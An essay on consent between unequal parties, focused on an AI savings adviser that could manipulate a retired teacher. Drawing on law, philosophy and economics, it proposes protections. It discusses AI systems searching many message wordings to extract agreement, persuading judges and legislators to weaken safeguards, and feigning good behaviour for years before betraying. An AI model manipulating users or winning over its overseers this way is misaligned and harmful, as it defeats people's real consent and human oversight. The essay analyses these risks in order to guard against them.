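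As in the last case, a stronger party can do wrong by using a weaker party's permission even when that permission is valid. If the adviser's relationship to the teacher is like the shopkeeper's to the child, the adviser has a duty not to exploit the teacher as well as a duty to ask her permission.

On this view, ordinary adults would keep their power to consent however clever AI systems became. The teacher values her independence and her nephew's future, and the existence of a more intelligent mind doesn't change that. Her claim against paternalism is less secure, because it depends on her understanding what she is doing, and the world could become too complicated for that. But Bromwich and Millum say a responsible person must be able to understand either the relevant information or the implications of not having it. The teacher may not understand the new financial products, but she can take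 responsibility for the gamble as long as she knows that she doesn't understand them and could lose money as a result. Medhi can't do this with the drug trial, because he doesn't realise that he has misunderstood it.

### Declining to look

Threshold views have to explain why differences above the threshold shouldn't matter, and so why the wisest and the most foolish adults should have the same say over their own lives. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, the political philosopher Ian Carter (2011) argues that to respect persons we must treat them as "opaque", attending only to their outward features as agents. A bank clerk who respects a customer checks that she is an adult and knows what she is signing, but he doesn't estimate how wise she is in order to decide how much of a say she should get.

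In *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021), Carter argues that a person's status should depend on whether she is within the range, not on where in the range she falls. He doesn't deny that the differences are real. In the same way, two points can be equally inside a circle even if one is nearer the centre.

An AI adviser that has modelled the teacher's mind from two years of messages may know how well she handles percentages and how tired she gets by evening. Carter's point about status suggests that the adviser can know these things and still respect her, provided they don't determine how much of a say she gets. If respect instead required ignorance, the adviser couldn't show it. A doctor who knows that a patient did badly at school can still ask for his permission exactly as she would ask a professor. Similarly, the adviser could use what it knows to explain a fee more clearly, as long as it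 still asked for the teacher's consent and accepted her answer.

Choosing the wording that will get a yes is harder to defend. The adviser asks her, so formally she has the same status as everyone else, but it has used the details of her mind to determine her answer. In *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, Bennett draws on Carter to argue that coercive interventions in offenders' brains violate the requirements of respect. Sending a well-chosen message is much less intrusive, but it also treats the mental processes behind her decision as something to act on.

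A person can also be too ready to overlook signs of incompetence. If the teacher began to develop dementia and gave her savings to a stranger, an adviser that ignored the signs would be neglecting her. People usually deal with this by presuming that an adult is competent until there is a reason for doubt. Den Hartogh gives two grounds for the presumption: we can't investigate everyone's competence for every decision, and we can treat each other as moral equals only if we don't try. An AI system could easily investigate competence for every decision, so only the moral ground would remain.

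Carter must also allow ordinary judgements of ability, such as an employer's view of a job applicant. Carter (2019) distinguishes two accounts in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*. In the first, only the state must treat citizens as opaque. In the second, individuals must do so for basic capacities of agency, and the state for some further capacities as well. A single adviser seems more like an individual, so it could assess the teacher's grasp of finance but not her standing to decide. An AI system that ran a whole country's pensions would be more like a state, so the stricter requirement would fit it better.

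### Rats, dogs and a stray cat

Animals are the clearest case of minds far weaker than ours. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka think that many animals want control over where they live and whom they live with, and call respect for their agency "the first principle of interspecies justice". Pepper and Healey, in *Interspecies Justice*, agree that animals sometimes have a right to decide for themselves, but deny that animals can consent. They think that consenting requires intending to waive a right, and a dog has no idea that she has any. The usual explanation, that animals aren't well enough informed, doesn't fit a dog who understands perfectly well what a walk involves.

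An animal can assent, which means willingly going along with something, or dissent, usually by struggling, hiding or refusing to move. A rat called Marley assents when she climbs onto her companion's open hand to ride inside his shirt. Assent makes an interaction permissible only if the animal gives it voluntarily and understands enough about what will happen. The evidence of assent also has to be stronger when more is at stake, so indifference may be enough for stroking a horse but not for riding one.

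Pepper and Healey leave open how much coercion invalidates an animal's assent. They say that assent doesn't count if someone obtains it by threatening the animal with violence or deprivation, but one of their examples of real assent is a dog who puts up with a bath to avoid being banished to the kitchen.

Under this account, humans could still consent however far AI systems surpassed them, because they would still know what a right is and how to waive one. But an AI system might ask permission for something no human could conceive of. Humans would then be more like Marley, who understands the shirt but not the tram that her companion is about to board. They could react to the part they understood, but they couldn't consent to the rest.

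Pepper and Healey's most troubling case is Hubert, a stray cat whom a man called Dan feeds through a Canadian winter. Hubert sometimes prefers to sit in the snow. Dan must leave him there, even though Hubert might get frostbite, because Hubert understands cold and has made his choice. Then a deadly virus spreads among the local strays. Hubert resists capture, but Pepper and Healey think Dan may catch him and have him vaccinated. Hubert can't understand the reason for the vaccination, so his refusal has no authority. It still carries some weight, because being caught will frighten him and it is good for him to get what he wants. If a cat is terrified of vets and needs only a minor operation, these considerations could be enough reason not to operate.

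An AI system that foresaw a danger it couldn't explain to us might claim to be in Dan's position, but it could at least tell us that the danger existed, and we could ask how often its earlier warnings had been right. Nobody can give Hubert such a warning. A person who refuses after hearing one knows she is taking a chance, so her refusal is much closer to the teacher's gamble than to a cat's panic.

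### Yes and no

Donna Rayhons, who lived in an Iowa nursing home, had severe dementia but was visibly happy when her husband Henry visited. He said she sometimes initiated sexual contact. The home's doctor judged that she could no longer consent, and prosecutors charged Henry with sexual abuse. The jury acquitted him because the prosecution couldn't prove that the alleged sex had taken place, so the verdict doesn't help much in deciding whether her consent could carry moral weight. Bromwich and Millum think her consent may well have been valid, although her carers could have stepped in if sex distressed her.

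The dispute is only about whether her yes was valid. If she had pushed Henry away, nobody would have needed to assess her competence before telling him to stop. Consent has to meet conditions because it changes what another person may do, and a refusal doesn't change that. The widow who won't sell her orchard needn't be well informed, or even have a reason.

A no can also be better evidence than a yes. In the earlier calculation, three in ten of the adviser's proposals were good, and with any one wording the teacher accepted 30% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. The adviser searched its drafts for one that she would accept. The same assumptions give these results for her refusals:

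| Wordings considered | Proposals she refuses, out of 100 | Share of refused proposals that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 76% |
| 10 | 43 | 98% |
| 20 | 25 | 99.9% |
| 60 | 3 | almost 100% |

The more wordings an adviser tries in order to get a person's agreement, the weaker the evidence her yes gives that the proposal is good for her. Continued refusal becomes stronger evidence that it is bad. If she refuses a proposal in all twenty wordings, it is almost certainly bad for her. Her refusals would be weaker evidence if she disliked some good proposals however the adviser worded them, but they would still be better evidence than a yes the adviser had worked to obtain.

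An answer is better evidence of what a person wants if the asker was trying to avoid it. For example, an insurer might save money if a patient declined an expensive operation, so its AI adviser would search for the wording most likely to make her refuse. Her yes would then be better evidence of what she wants than her no.

Doctors may accept a fourteen-year-old's consent to treatment and override her refusal, and Den Hartogh observes that they also tend to question a patient's competence only when he refuses. These practices seem to contradict the claim that a weaker party's refusal keeps its force, but the treatment is for the patient's own benefit, and only that could justify overriding a refusal on paternalistic grounds. The same argument could not justify taking the girl's kidney for someone else. When the asker is the one who gains, it is the consent that needs checking. If a savings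 firm tested its clients' competence only after they refused, it could use the tests to ignore their refusals.

The firm will say that standing authority is good for the teacher too, and it may be right. It still isn't entitled to override her, because she is an adult who can take responsibility for refusing. But weaker parties, such as children, depend on someone other than the asker to judge what is good for them.

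A more serious difficulty is that a skilled persuader can prevent refusals. In the table, refusals become more reliable as the asker searches more widely for the right words, but they also become rarer, falling from 88 in a hundred to 3. The teacher's refusal would be excellent evidence, but she would hardly ever refuse. An asker can also avoid refusals without searching for words. The babysitter who puts the paints away never hears that the child doesn't want to go outside, and almost everyone in the phone experiment handed over their phone.

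Pepper and Healey recognise that a frightened animal may not resist, and they accept assent only if the animal had a real chance to dissent. Someone who knows a dog can at least see when she is frightened, but a person whom an adviser has skilfully persuaded may look and feel entirely at ease. Requiring active agreement for important decisions would stop the adviser from treating her silence as permission. However, an adviser that can keep her from refusing can often also get her to agree enthusiastically.

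## Which protections let the weaker side's consent count?

English judges have long dealt with people who agreed to something willingly because they trusted whoever asked. In 1807 Lord Eldon said the court should ask what had produced the intention to agree, and judges still ask this in cases of undue influence. A court can cancel a gift or contract if one party misused influence over the other to get it, even without threats or lies. In one nineteenth-century case, a father in debt got his children to pledge money due to them under a family settlement as security for his mortgages. There was no direct evidence that he had pressed them, but they were still partly under his control and knew little about business, so the judge required him to show that they had acted freely. He never came to court, and the children won.

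### The Old Rectory

The leading modern case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. In 1988 Mrs Etridge and her husband were buying a house in Hampshire for £505,000. It was to belong to her alone, but he arranged the finance and she took no part in the negotiations. At a solicitor's office she signed a charge that made the house security for her husband's debts to the bank, with no upper limit. The solicitor wrote on the document that he had explained it and that she had said she understood, but he had explained nothing. She had signed without reading it because she trusted her husband. In 1990 the bank demanded its money, and it then sued for possession of the house.

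She lost. The trial judge found that her husband had not used undue influence and that she would have signed even after a full explanation. The solicitors admitted that they had failed in their duty, but they had to pay her only £2 because she would have signed anyway. The Lords added that the bank could rely on the solicitor's statement, since it had no way of knowing that the statement was false.

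The rules from the case are more protective than its result. A person who alleges undue influence normally has to prove it. But if she shows that she trusted the other party to manage her financial affairs, and that ordinary motives don't readily explain the deal, the court can infer that he abused her trust unless he produces evidence that he didn't. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all five judges supported, explained that if trust alone shifted the burden, the law would have to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent. A deal needs a better explanation the worse it is for the weaker party.

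In a few relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the weaker party doesn't have to prove that she trusted the stronger one. The court presumes that the stronger party had influence over her, and he can argue only that he didn't misuse it.

The retired teacher could easily show that she trusted an adviser that had handled her savings for two years. She might fail to show that the deal needed explaining, because plenty of people let investment firms trade for them. If the court decided that it did, the burden of proof would shift to the firm, whose most relevant evidence would be its drafts and its forecasts of her replies. A firm that had deleted those records would have little to offer the court. Without that shift, she would need records that only the firm holds to prove how the adviser chose its words. A legislature could go further and add AI advisers that model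 their clients to the list that includes solicitors and doctors. It could also declare that any search for wording the client will accept calls for an explanation.

### An adviser of her own

In the Etridge cases, the bank held a contract with a wife whose husband had influence over her. The Lords therefore required banks to take precautions whenever one partner offers to guarantee the other's debts. The bank must write to the wife directly, tell her why it wants a solicitor's confirmation, and send details of her husband's debts to her solicitor. The solicitor must meet her without her husband, explain in plain language that she could lose her home and go bankrupt, and make clear that the decision is hers. He can advise her against signing but can't normally forbid it, though he should refuse to act if someone is obviously and grievously wronging her.

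These steps do much more to help her understand the transaction than to help her decide freely. Lord Nicholls accepted that someone can understand a transaction fully and still be acting under another person's influence. Lawyers for the wives argued that the advice was often so perfunctory that the system was a charade. The Law Society's *Undue influence* reports that many negligence claims arose because solicitors saw their role as "little more than a formality". Almost 25 years after the judgment, banks and solicitors still follow the rules, according to *Undue influence and joint borrowers* (2025), a note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

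The House of Lords decided against asking solicitors to confirm that the wife was acting freely. It reasoned that solicitors would lack the information they needed, most wives would resent the questions, and nobody could investigate what a couple say to each other at home. The Lords also let one solicitor advise both husband and wife, partly because a separate one would often cost significantly more.

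Some of these reasons are weaker when the influence comes from an AI system. Its conversations with the teacher are in writing, and an AI adviser that worked only for her might cost very little. It could read the whole record and ask the firm for the discarded drafts. Unlike a solicitor, it could also predict her answers and warn her that she would probably refuse if the fees came first. That would give her some of the information about herself that the firm's adviser already has.

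Such an adviser would have to be loyal to her, so she, rather than the firm, should choose it, and it should earn nothing from her decision. It should also run on a different model from the firm's, because two systems built on the same model may make the same mistakes, and she would take their agreement as confirmation. Even a loyal adviser could start steering her for her own good. A judge quoted in Etridge said that independent advice need not mean independent approval, which seems a sensible limit here too. Her adviser should explain the offer, point out what the firm left out, and leave the choice to her.

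### A people's consent

Indigenous peoples often face governments and companies with far more money, lawyers and technical knowledge. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, tells states to consult them in good faith through their own representative institutions "to obtain their free and informed consent" before approving projects that affect their lands. This wording leaves open to argument whether a project can go ahead if they refuse. The article on relocation is stricter, since it rules out moving a people from their land without their free, prior and informed consent.

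In 1996 Ecuador gave an oil consortium the right to explore an area that included much of the territory of the Kichwa people of Sarayaku, without consulting them. The company later tried to win their agreement itself, partly by offering money, and buried explosives on their land for seismic tests. In 2012 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Ecuador had violated their right to consultation. It also held that a state can't hand over consultation to the company that wants the people's resources.

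The Declaration isn't a treaty, but some countries have given it legal force. According to a report to the UN Human Rights Council, Ecuador's 2008 constitution makes human rights instruments, including the Declaration, directly enforceable. The same report records that indigenous peoples still describe numerous and growing violations, including failures to seek their consent.

The Sarayaku ruling suggests that whoever gains from consent shouldn't run the process of seeking it. Consent by a whole people can also cover the combined effect of many deals, which the separate sales in Carlsmith's paperclip story left out. For example, the teacher's firm might collect standing authorities from half the pensioners in her town, though nobody agreed to let it control the town's savings. An association of clients could negotiate in public over how much the firm may control in total, before the firm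 approached anyone individually. But the association's majority might reject terms that some members wanted, and the firm could try to sway its leaders one at a time.

### Agreement that the law doesn't count as consent

In California, agreement that a business obtains through a dark pattern on a website or app is not consent. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024) quotes the state's privacy statute, which defines a dark pattern as a user interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The National Law Review's *California Regulator Cautions Businesses Against the Use of Dark Patterns* (2024) adds that the effect on consumers matters rather than the business's intent, so a regulator doesn't have to decide whether a machine can intend anything.

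California's regulations also cover people who are trying to opt out. Under the text in Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent*, a business may break the rules if it makes people wait on a webpage for no reason or leaves circular links unfixed in the opt-out process. If the consent is invalid, everything the business did with the data based on it may also be unlawful. Carlton Fields' *Consent West-Winds* put the penalties in 2024 at up to $2,500 per violation and $7,500 for wilful ones.

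The statute concerns permission to use personal information, not permission to trade with someone's savings, although the teacher's ticked box looks like the sort of design the law is aimed at. Carlton Fields also notes an exclusion for data that a federal financial privacy law already covers. Even if California extended the rule to savings, a regulator might not count sixty drafts of a chat message as a "user interface".

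The European Union's AI Act addresses manipulation by AI systems directly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out what a regulator would have to show under Article 5(1)(a):

- Someone sold, supplied or used an AI system.
- The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect was to impair people's ability to make an informed decision appreciably, so that they decided something they otherwise wouldn't have.
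- The result caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the behaviour and the harm. Article 5(1)(b) has the same requirements about behaviour and harm, but applies to systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Neither ban requires an intention to manipulate.

The European Commission's guidelines give examples close to the teacher's case, such as a system that targets older people with deceptive personalised offers and one that directs advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes. But the guidelines also allow a good deal of persuasion. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the guidelines call personalised advertising "not inherently manipulative". According to DLA Piper (2025), lawful persuasion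 may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it also explains the AI system's objectives and how the system works.

That last condition would help the teacher, because an adviser that sent her forty carefully selected claims would have a stronger legal position if it told her how it had selected them. The request on a lonely evening is more likely to count as manipulation, since the guidelines describe manipulative techniques as ones that exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation. Her age would bring her under Article 5(1)(b) only if the adviser exploited a vulnerability that came from it.

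The largest gap is that both bans require significant harm. If the adviser tricked her into signing and then traded well, it would probably break neither ban, even though it had moved her money without valid permission. A rule of consent forbids that whether or not she ends up richer. English law is closer to such a rule here, because a finding of undue influence doesn't require a bad deal, though people seldom complain about good deals.

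The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its global annual turnover (Pingen, 2025). The guidelines explain the conditions mostly through hypothetical cases. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the authority to interpret the law (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). Until that court rules on a persuasive adviser, a firm can only estimate how much distortion and harm would break the law. A fine alone wouldn't give the teacher back control of her money, whereas an English court could do so by cancelling the agreement.

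### When persuaders compete

Instead of restraining one persuader, a society could make sure that people hear from several. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that this doesn't always help. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The others buy only if the better one is more likely than not to work well. Each company must decide whether to reveal how well its own drug works, and their shares of all patients come out as follows:

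| | Company B says nothing | Company B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company A says nothing | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| Company A reveals | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

Drug companies A and B each sell more by disclosing nothing, whatever the other does. Competition therefore leaves patients with no information, whereas the two companies would reveal everything if they colluded to maximise their joint sales. If each company could also publish trials of its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

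The general result depends on a condition that Gentzkow and Kamenica call "Blackwell-connected". The condition holds if, whatever the others disclose, each persuader could by itself produce any result that is more informative than the others' disclosures alone and that all the persuaders could produce together. Collusion then can't produce a more informative result than competition, regardless of the persuaders' preferences. If colluders would reveal more than competitors do, at least one persuader must prefer the collusive outcome and could bring it about alone, so the competitors can't have been in equilibrium. When the condition fails, competition reveals less than collusion for some preferences the persuaders could have.

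For advisers competing for the teacher's savings, this means each must be able to examine and publish the others' fees, risks and results as well as its own. The guarantee also only compares competition with collusion. If every firm would rather she didn't think about managing her own money, the firms might reveal nothing about that option whether they collude or compete.

The model assumes that everyone sees the evidence, that producing it takes no resources, and that the persuaders act simultaneously without private information. It also assumes that the listener can process everything without effort, so nobody can drown out a rival with useless messages. This last assumption is hard to maintain when AI persuaders produce so many claims. Limiting how much each persuader may send would make real competition more like the model.

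Other work is more encouraging. In a laboratory experiment also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that two rivals who revealed information publicly, one after the other, revealed more in total than a single persuader did. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) studies a listener who sees what kind of information each persuader has committed to provide and then picks one to deal with. If the persuaders are even slightly unsure about each other's preferences, the listener gets all the benefit of the information. But a client could benefit in this way only if advisers published how they make recommendations and she could trust them to follow those methods.

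### Slowing the adviser down

Limits on speed and volume have experimental support, since AI persuaders held to roughly human speed and length were no longer more persuasive than coached debaters. A regulator could also check such a limit by counting words. But the teacher would still face something as persuasive as an elite debater, and the firm could still search through sixty drafts that each kept to the limit. She would also need a limit on the search, and enforcing it would require access to the firm's records.

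If she must confirm her answer after a two-week waiting period, it matters much less that the request came on a Sunday evening when she was lonely. The adviser shouldn't contact her about the decision during those weeks, or the delay would only give it more time to persuade her. In the persuasion experiments, the effects on opinion had mostly worn off months later, but that is weak evidence about what would happen in two weeks.

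The confirmation could also undo some of the harm from a search. In the earlier calculation, an adviser that searched through 60 wordings got her to accept nearly all of 30 good proposals and about 67 of 70 bad ones. Suppose an independent bank then asks her to confirm each acceptance on a standard form. If she answers the form as she would any single fixed wording, accepting 30% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones, she confirms about 9 good proposals and 3 bad ones, almost exactly what she would have accepted if the adviser had never searched.

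This is useful because an inspector can check one form far more easily than two years of conversation. The calculation assumes, though, that the adviser's messages haven't changed how she answers the form. If they have changed her wishes, or if she confirms just to be consistent, the second answer will be worth less.

Easy withdrawal and automatic expiry limit how long a mistake lasts, but neither reverses trades already made. A law could forbid requests that risk the gravest mistakes. Lord Nicholls observed that only a complete ban on such guarantees could ensure that no wife ever signed one under undue influence. The Lords didn't want a ban, because couples should be free to borrow against their homes. A narrower ban restricts freedom less. The teacher loses little if advisers may not ask her for authority she can't revoke, or for permission to switch off the protections.

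She could have most of these protections at once. The firm would ask for authority over a fixed part of her savings, using the same standard text it sent to every client. Her own adviser would read the request with her, and the firm's adviser would stay silent about it for two weeks. Her bank would then ask her to confirm, and the authority would lapse after three months unless she renewed it. If she later disputed the agreement, the firm would have to show how it had obtained her consent. Because the permission is meant to save her trouble, all these steps would make sense only for large decisions, and an ordinary yes is enough for a £20 trade.

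### If the persuader can reach the referees

These protections depend on someone besides the teacher being harder to influence than she is. The persuasion experiments tested members of the public rather than judges or legislators, but holding one of those offices probably doesn't make anyone immune to persuasion.

| Protection | What it repairs | If the persuader can influence the people involved |
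|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof on the asker | The asker holds the evidence | Fails if the court believes a false account |
| Independent adviser | She doesn't understand the offer | Fails, and may leave her worse off |
| Consent by a group | Nobody agreed to the combined effect | Weakens as it wins over members or leaders |
| Rival persuaders | She hears one side | Fails if it can drown out or win over the rivals |
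| Limits on speed and volume | She can't keep up | Hold until someone changes the limit |
| Delay and a standard form | The asker chose the moment and the words | Hold, unless its influence outlasts the delay |
| Automatic expiry | She forgets to withdraw | Holds, unless it persuades her to renew |
| Forbidden requests | Her answer can't be a safe guide | Hold until lawmakers lift the ban |

A compromised adviser can be worse than none, as Mrs Etridge's case illustrates. The solicitor's false statement gave the bank a good reason to rely on her signature without protecting her. If the firm's system could win over the teacher's own adviser, she would sign with more confidence, and a court would have less reason to doubt her consent. Recourse, which Kumar also calls for, has the same weakness if the stronger party can influence whoever hears the appeal.

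Protections that need no judgement at the time of the decision resist persuasion better than those that do. A bank's computer can reject a trade on the ninth day of a fourteen-day wait without considering anyone's arguments. A persuader would have to get the rule changed, which usually means winning over many people who hear from opponents and have to give public reasons. That safeguard is much weaker if the persuader can write to each legislator privately, because it can then give each one a different argument and no rival will see them all. A requirement to publish every message an AI system sends to legislators about the rules would remove some of that advantage.

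Lawmakers could also make the protections slow to repeal, for example by requiring two votes with an election between them. But the same delay would keep a bad rule in force, such as a word limit that stopped the teacher's own adviser from explaining a complicated risk. A system that could also influence voters might still get the protections repealed by swaying the election.

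## Why would the stronger side keep the rule, and would another rule serve better?

If a persuader can win over the courts and legislators that enforce a rule of consent, the rule will hold only while the persuader has its own reasons to keep it. The persuader might still benefit from cooperating, or somebody might still be able to stop or punish it. It might also care about people deciding for themselves.

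Self-interest gives weak support to a rule of consent, because the stronger side can break the rule without being noticed. Suppose a firm earns £300 by manipulating a client into signing, and would lose £10,000 in compensation and lost business if she found out. Manipulation is then profitable on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 3%. If the firm took her savings without asking, she would see it on her next statement, but she would probably never know that its adviser had chosen the wording of a request from sixty drafts. Self-interest alone could therefore lead the firm to keep asking for her permission while manipulating her answer each time.

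### While the two sides are evenly matched

Carlsmith lists several practical benefits of liberal norms. Tolerant societies attract talented people. For example, many European scientists, some of them German, worked on the American atomic bomb rather than for the Nazis. Secure boundaries also save resources otherwise wasted on fighting. He grants that these benefits often depend on the parties having roughly equal power. Two farmers of similar strength respect each other's fences partly because a feud would ruin both, but a farmer with a private army has less to fear from one.

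He still doesn't think we should dismiss the practical benefits. On the way to much more powerful AI, there may be crucial stages when neither humans nor AI systems can be confident of winning a conflict. If they cooperated at those stages, we might not have to trust any single concentration of power, human or artificial. If AI systems could expect a fair share of influence afterwards, they would have more reason to help build that future than to resist it.

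These are good reasons to make a bargain early, but they don't explain why the stronger side would honour it later. Carlsmith also suggests that humans came to value liberal norms partly because the norms worked, so their power shouldn't surprise us. But they worked among people of roughly similar abilities, so their record is little evidence of what happens when one side is far more capable.

Cooperation may benefit the stronger side only while technology is immature. A human who wants allies has to be generous, charming or fair, whereas an AI system could make copies of itself instead. Few people can behave well for twenty years while waiting for the best moment to betray everyone, because most human decency comes from feelings that people can't switch off. A patient AI system might manage it, so its good reputation would be weaker evidence of what it will do next than a person's.

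Advanced technology might also make promises more reliable. Two AI systems could jointly build a third solely to carry out their agreement, then gradually hand over resources to it. That could work between systems that can inspect each other's designs. Humans who couldn't understand the third system would have to rely on someone else's account of what it would do.

### Institutions that outlast a bargain

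Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a legal scholar, give the most optimistic reply in *Liberalism Forever*. They argue that markets and democracy will remain the best way to run society even with advanced AI and settlements in space. They compare today's pessimists to Marx, who identified real dangers in early industrial society but didn't foresee how liberal institutions would respond to them.

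One of their arguments addresses the problem Carlsmith's reasons leave open. It uses a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a rich elite faces a poor majority that might revolt. The elite offers to share its wealth, but the poor know it will have no reason to keep its promise once the danger of revolt has passed, so they reject the offer and revolt. Giving the poor the vote instead solves the problem, because they can keep setting taxes after the danger has passed, and the vote is hard to take back.

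Goldstein and Salib accept that elites would have no special reason to share if the risk of revolt fell to zero, but they doubt that it will. New technology might give ordinary citizens access to powerful weapons, though relying on that is frightening. AI agents might also have their own goals and come into conflict with human leaders. But a ruler who feared his AI workers would have a reason to bargain with them, not with ordinary citizens.

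Goldstein and Salib also point out that parties with very different abilities can gain from trade. Even if AI systems did everything better than humans, they might do best to concentrate on their most valuable work and pay humans to do the rest. This could fail, they note, if AI systems and humans needed the same scarce resources, or if talking to humans became too expensive. Gains from trade explain why a stronger party would want what humans can offer, but not why it would pay for something it could take.

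In a working democracy, the stronger side would keep the rule because the law enforces it. Goldstein and Salib expect voters to tax the profits of AI, and they doubt that any single institution would come to dominate, since elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to prevent it. All this depends on voters continuing to make up their own minds. Goldstein and Salib warn that whoever bought the most computing power could create the most AI voters, and they suggest capping AI systems' share of the vote or limiting how fast the systems reproduce. However, a persuasive system wouldn't need new voters if it could change the minds of existing ones, and they don't discuss manipulation by AI.

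The omission matters most for their argument that democracy corrects its own mistakes. They say voters don't have to know the best policy in advance, as long as they can tell when things are going badly and remove the government. That is usually not much to ask, but a government with a good enough persuader could keep voters content with bad results, just as the spring articles could leave the teacher delighted that she had signed.

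Goldstein and Salib also consider an AI system that works out its own moral conclusions and is allowed to promote them only by arguing in public. They think it might struggle to convince humanity. The experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters make this less certain, although those effects mostly faded within months and concerned ordinary policy questions.

### An AI that cares what people want

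If neither self-interest nor enforcement is enough, the rule depends on the stronger side's values. Carlsmith calls agents "nice" if they give some intrinsic weight to other agents' preferences. He describes an interview in which Yudkowsky asks the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens who do something like factory farming. Fridman eventually agrees that he wouldn't slaughter them all to escape. Yudkowsky thinks this niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and won't appear in AI systems by default.

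Even if developers could train an AI system to be nice in this sense, it might not keep a rule of consent. A nice adviser would count the teacher's wish to control her money as a reason, but might decide that other reasons outweighed it. It might also change her wishes and then satisfy the new ones. To keep the rule when nobody could force it to, the adviser would have to care how she came to agree as well as whether she gets what she wants.

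An AI system that cared about people might also prefer a different rule. Four candidates would each forbid something different and need a different judge:

| Rule | What it forbids | Who judges whether someone has kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical consent | Acts that people would refuse if they knew and understood more | Whoever works out what they would say |
| Non-interference | Crossing into what belongs to others, perhaps including their minds | Whoever draws the boundaries |
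| Benevolent guardianship | Acts that leave people worse off | The guardian, or someone able to check its work |
| A smaller power gap | Getting too far ahead of everyone else | Whoever measures the lead |

### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known version of hypothetical consent for AI is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". As Carlsmith describes it, an extremely advanced AI system would do what existing humans would want if they were "idealized", to the extent that those idealized humans would want the same things. The last condition offers some protection, because the system wouldn't impose on everyone a wish that only some of the idealized humans shared.

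Under this rule, the stronger party would gain nothing by searching through sixty wordings, since no actual person has to say yes, but it could manipulate the idealization instead. Somebody must decide what the idealized teacher knows, how she reasons and which of her present feelings count as mistakes. A firm that wanted her savings could choose assumptions under which she would hand them over. If the real teacher objected, the firm could reply that she would agree if she understood more. She could hardly disprove that, although she could contradict a false report of what she had actually said.

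Whose wishes are included also matters. Yudkowsky thought that programmers who could have the system extrapolate only their own wishes should include all of humanity's, for reasons such as fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith thinks the same reasons may apply to AI systems that matter morally, if we already share the world with them. Yudkowsky also worried that the procedure might approve of slavery if enough people wanted suffering slaves. The slaves would then need a protection that didn't depend on what everyone else would want.

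An example from Carlsmith shows why the procedure can't authorize everything by itself. A woman is drowning, and her son asks a genie what he ought to do. By the time the genie answers that he should have saved her, she is dead. Similarly, people who take over the world to find out whether they should have done so may learn the answer too late. Setting up the procedure needs some justification before the procedure can produce one. If setting it up takes control away from people, their actual consent is the obvious candidate.

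Extrapolation could also be useful as advice. Goldstein and Salib distinguish an AI system that everyone must obey from one that may only propose and defend its conclusions. An adviser could likewise tell the teacher what it thinks she would want on reflection, and then ask her. She would still give her own answer, though the adviser's wording of the question could influence it.

### Leaving other minds alone

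A rule of non-interference would require an AI system to stay out of whatever belongs to others unless it was preventing a worse violation. An adviser that may not touch the teacher's savings, whatever she says, has no reason to search for words that would get her to agree. But she wants some help with her savings, and a rule with no exception for consent would also forbid operating on a patient or entering a friend's house for dinner. People need to be able to give permission, and once they can, a persuader can try to get it from them.

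The rule is harder to apply to minds than to land, because people can stay off a field, but everything the teacher reads influences her a little. A ban on all influence would end conversation, and a ban on manipulation alone would bring back the disagreements about what manipulation is. A workable rule might forbid particular methods, such as drugging people, altering their brains without permission, or choosing messages by predicting what decision each would produce. An inspector with access to the firm's records could check whether it had used a forbidden method without having to decide whether the teacher's choice was authentic. The firm could still look for a method that wasn't on the list.

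The parties also have to settle where the boundaries lie. Carlsmith asks whether a society may tax rich paperclip-makers to help the many poor who would rather make staples, and he doubts that the answers to such questions are natural enough for most agents to converge on them. If the parties set the boundaries by agreement, non-interference rests on an earlier act of consent. Otherwise the stronger side will probably set them, and it could then obey the rule fully while leaving most of what matters to the weaker side unprotected.

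### A guardian that knows best

Benevolent guardianship seems more attractive if the guardian leaves people free to disagree with it. Sunstein (2024), a Harvard legal scholar and co-author of *Nudge*, develops this idea for consumers in *Brave New World?*. He describes "Choice Engines", which use some information about a person and her preferences to recommend what she ought to choose. Someone who wants a laptop that weighs under three pounds and costs under $1,200 gets a short list. An engine might also enrol an employee in the pension plan that seems best for her and let her opt out.

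His case for personalizing such help is strong. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people without self-control problems than on the people who need them. The average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. Another study found that car buyers would pay only 16 to 39 cents more for a car that saved them a dollar in fuel, even after the researchers discounted the future savings. A system that could identify who was making which mistake could help those people and leave everyone else alone.

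In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that such engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity while helping people overcome missing information and biases. He also warns that self-interested designers could exploit the same weaknesses and calls for legal safeguards, so he isn't defending the savings firm's adviser. The question is whether an honestly designed engine that identifies the teacher's interests better than she does can steer her and still respect her freedom.

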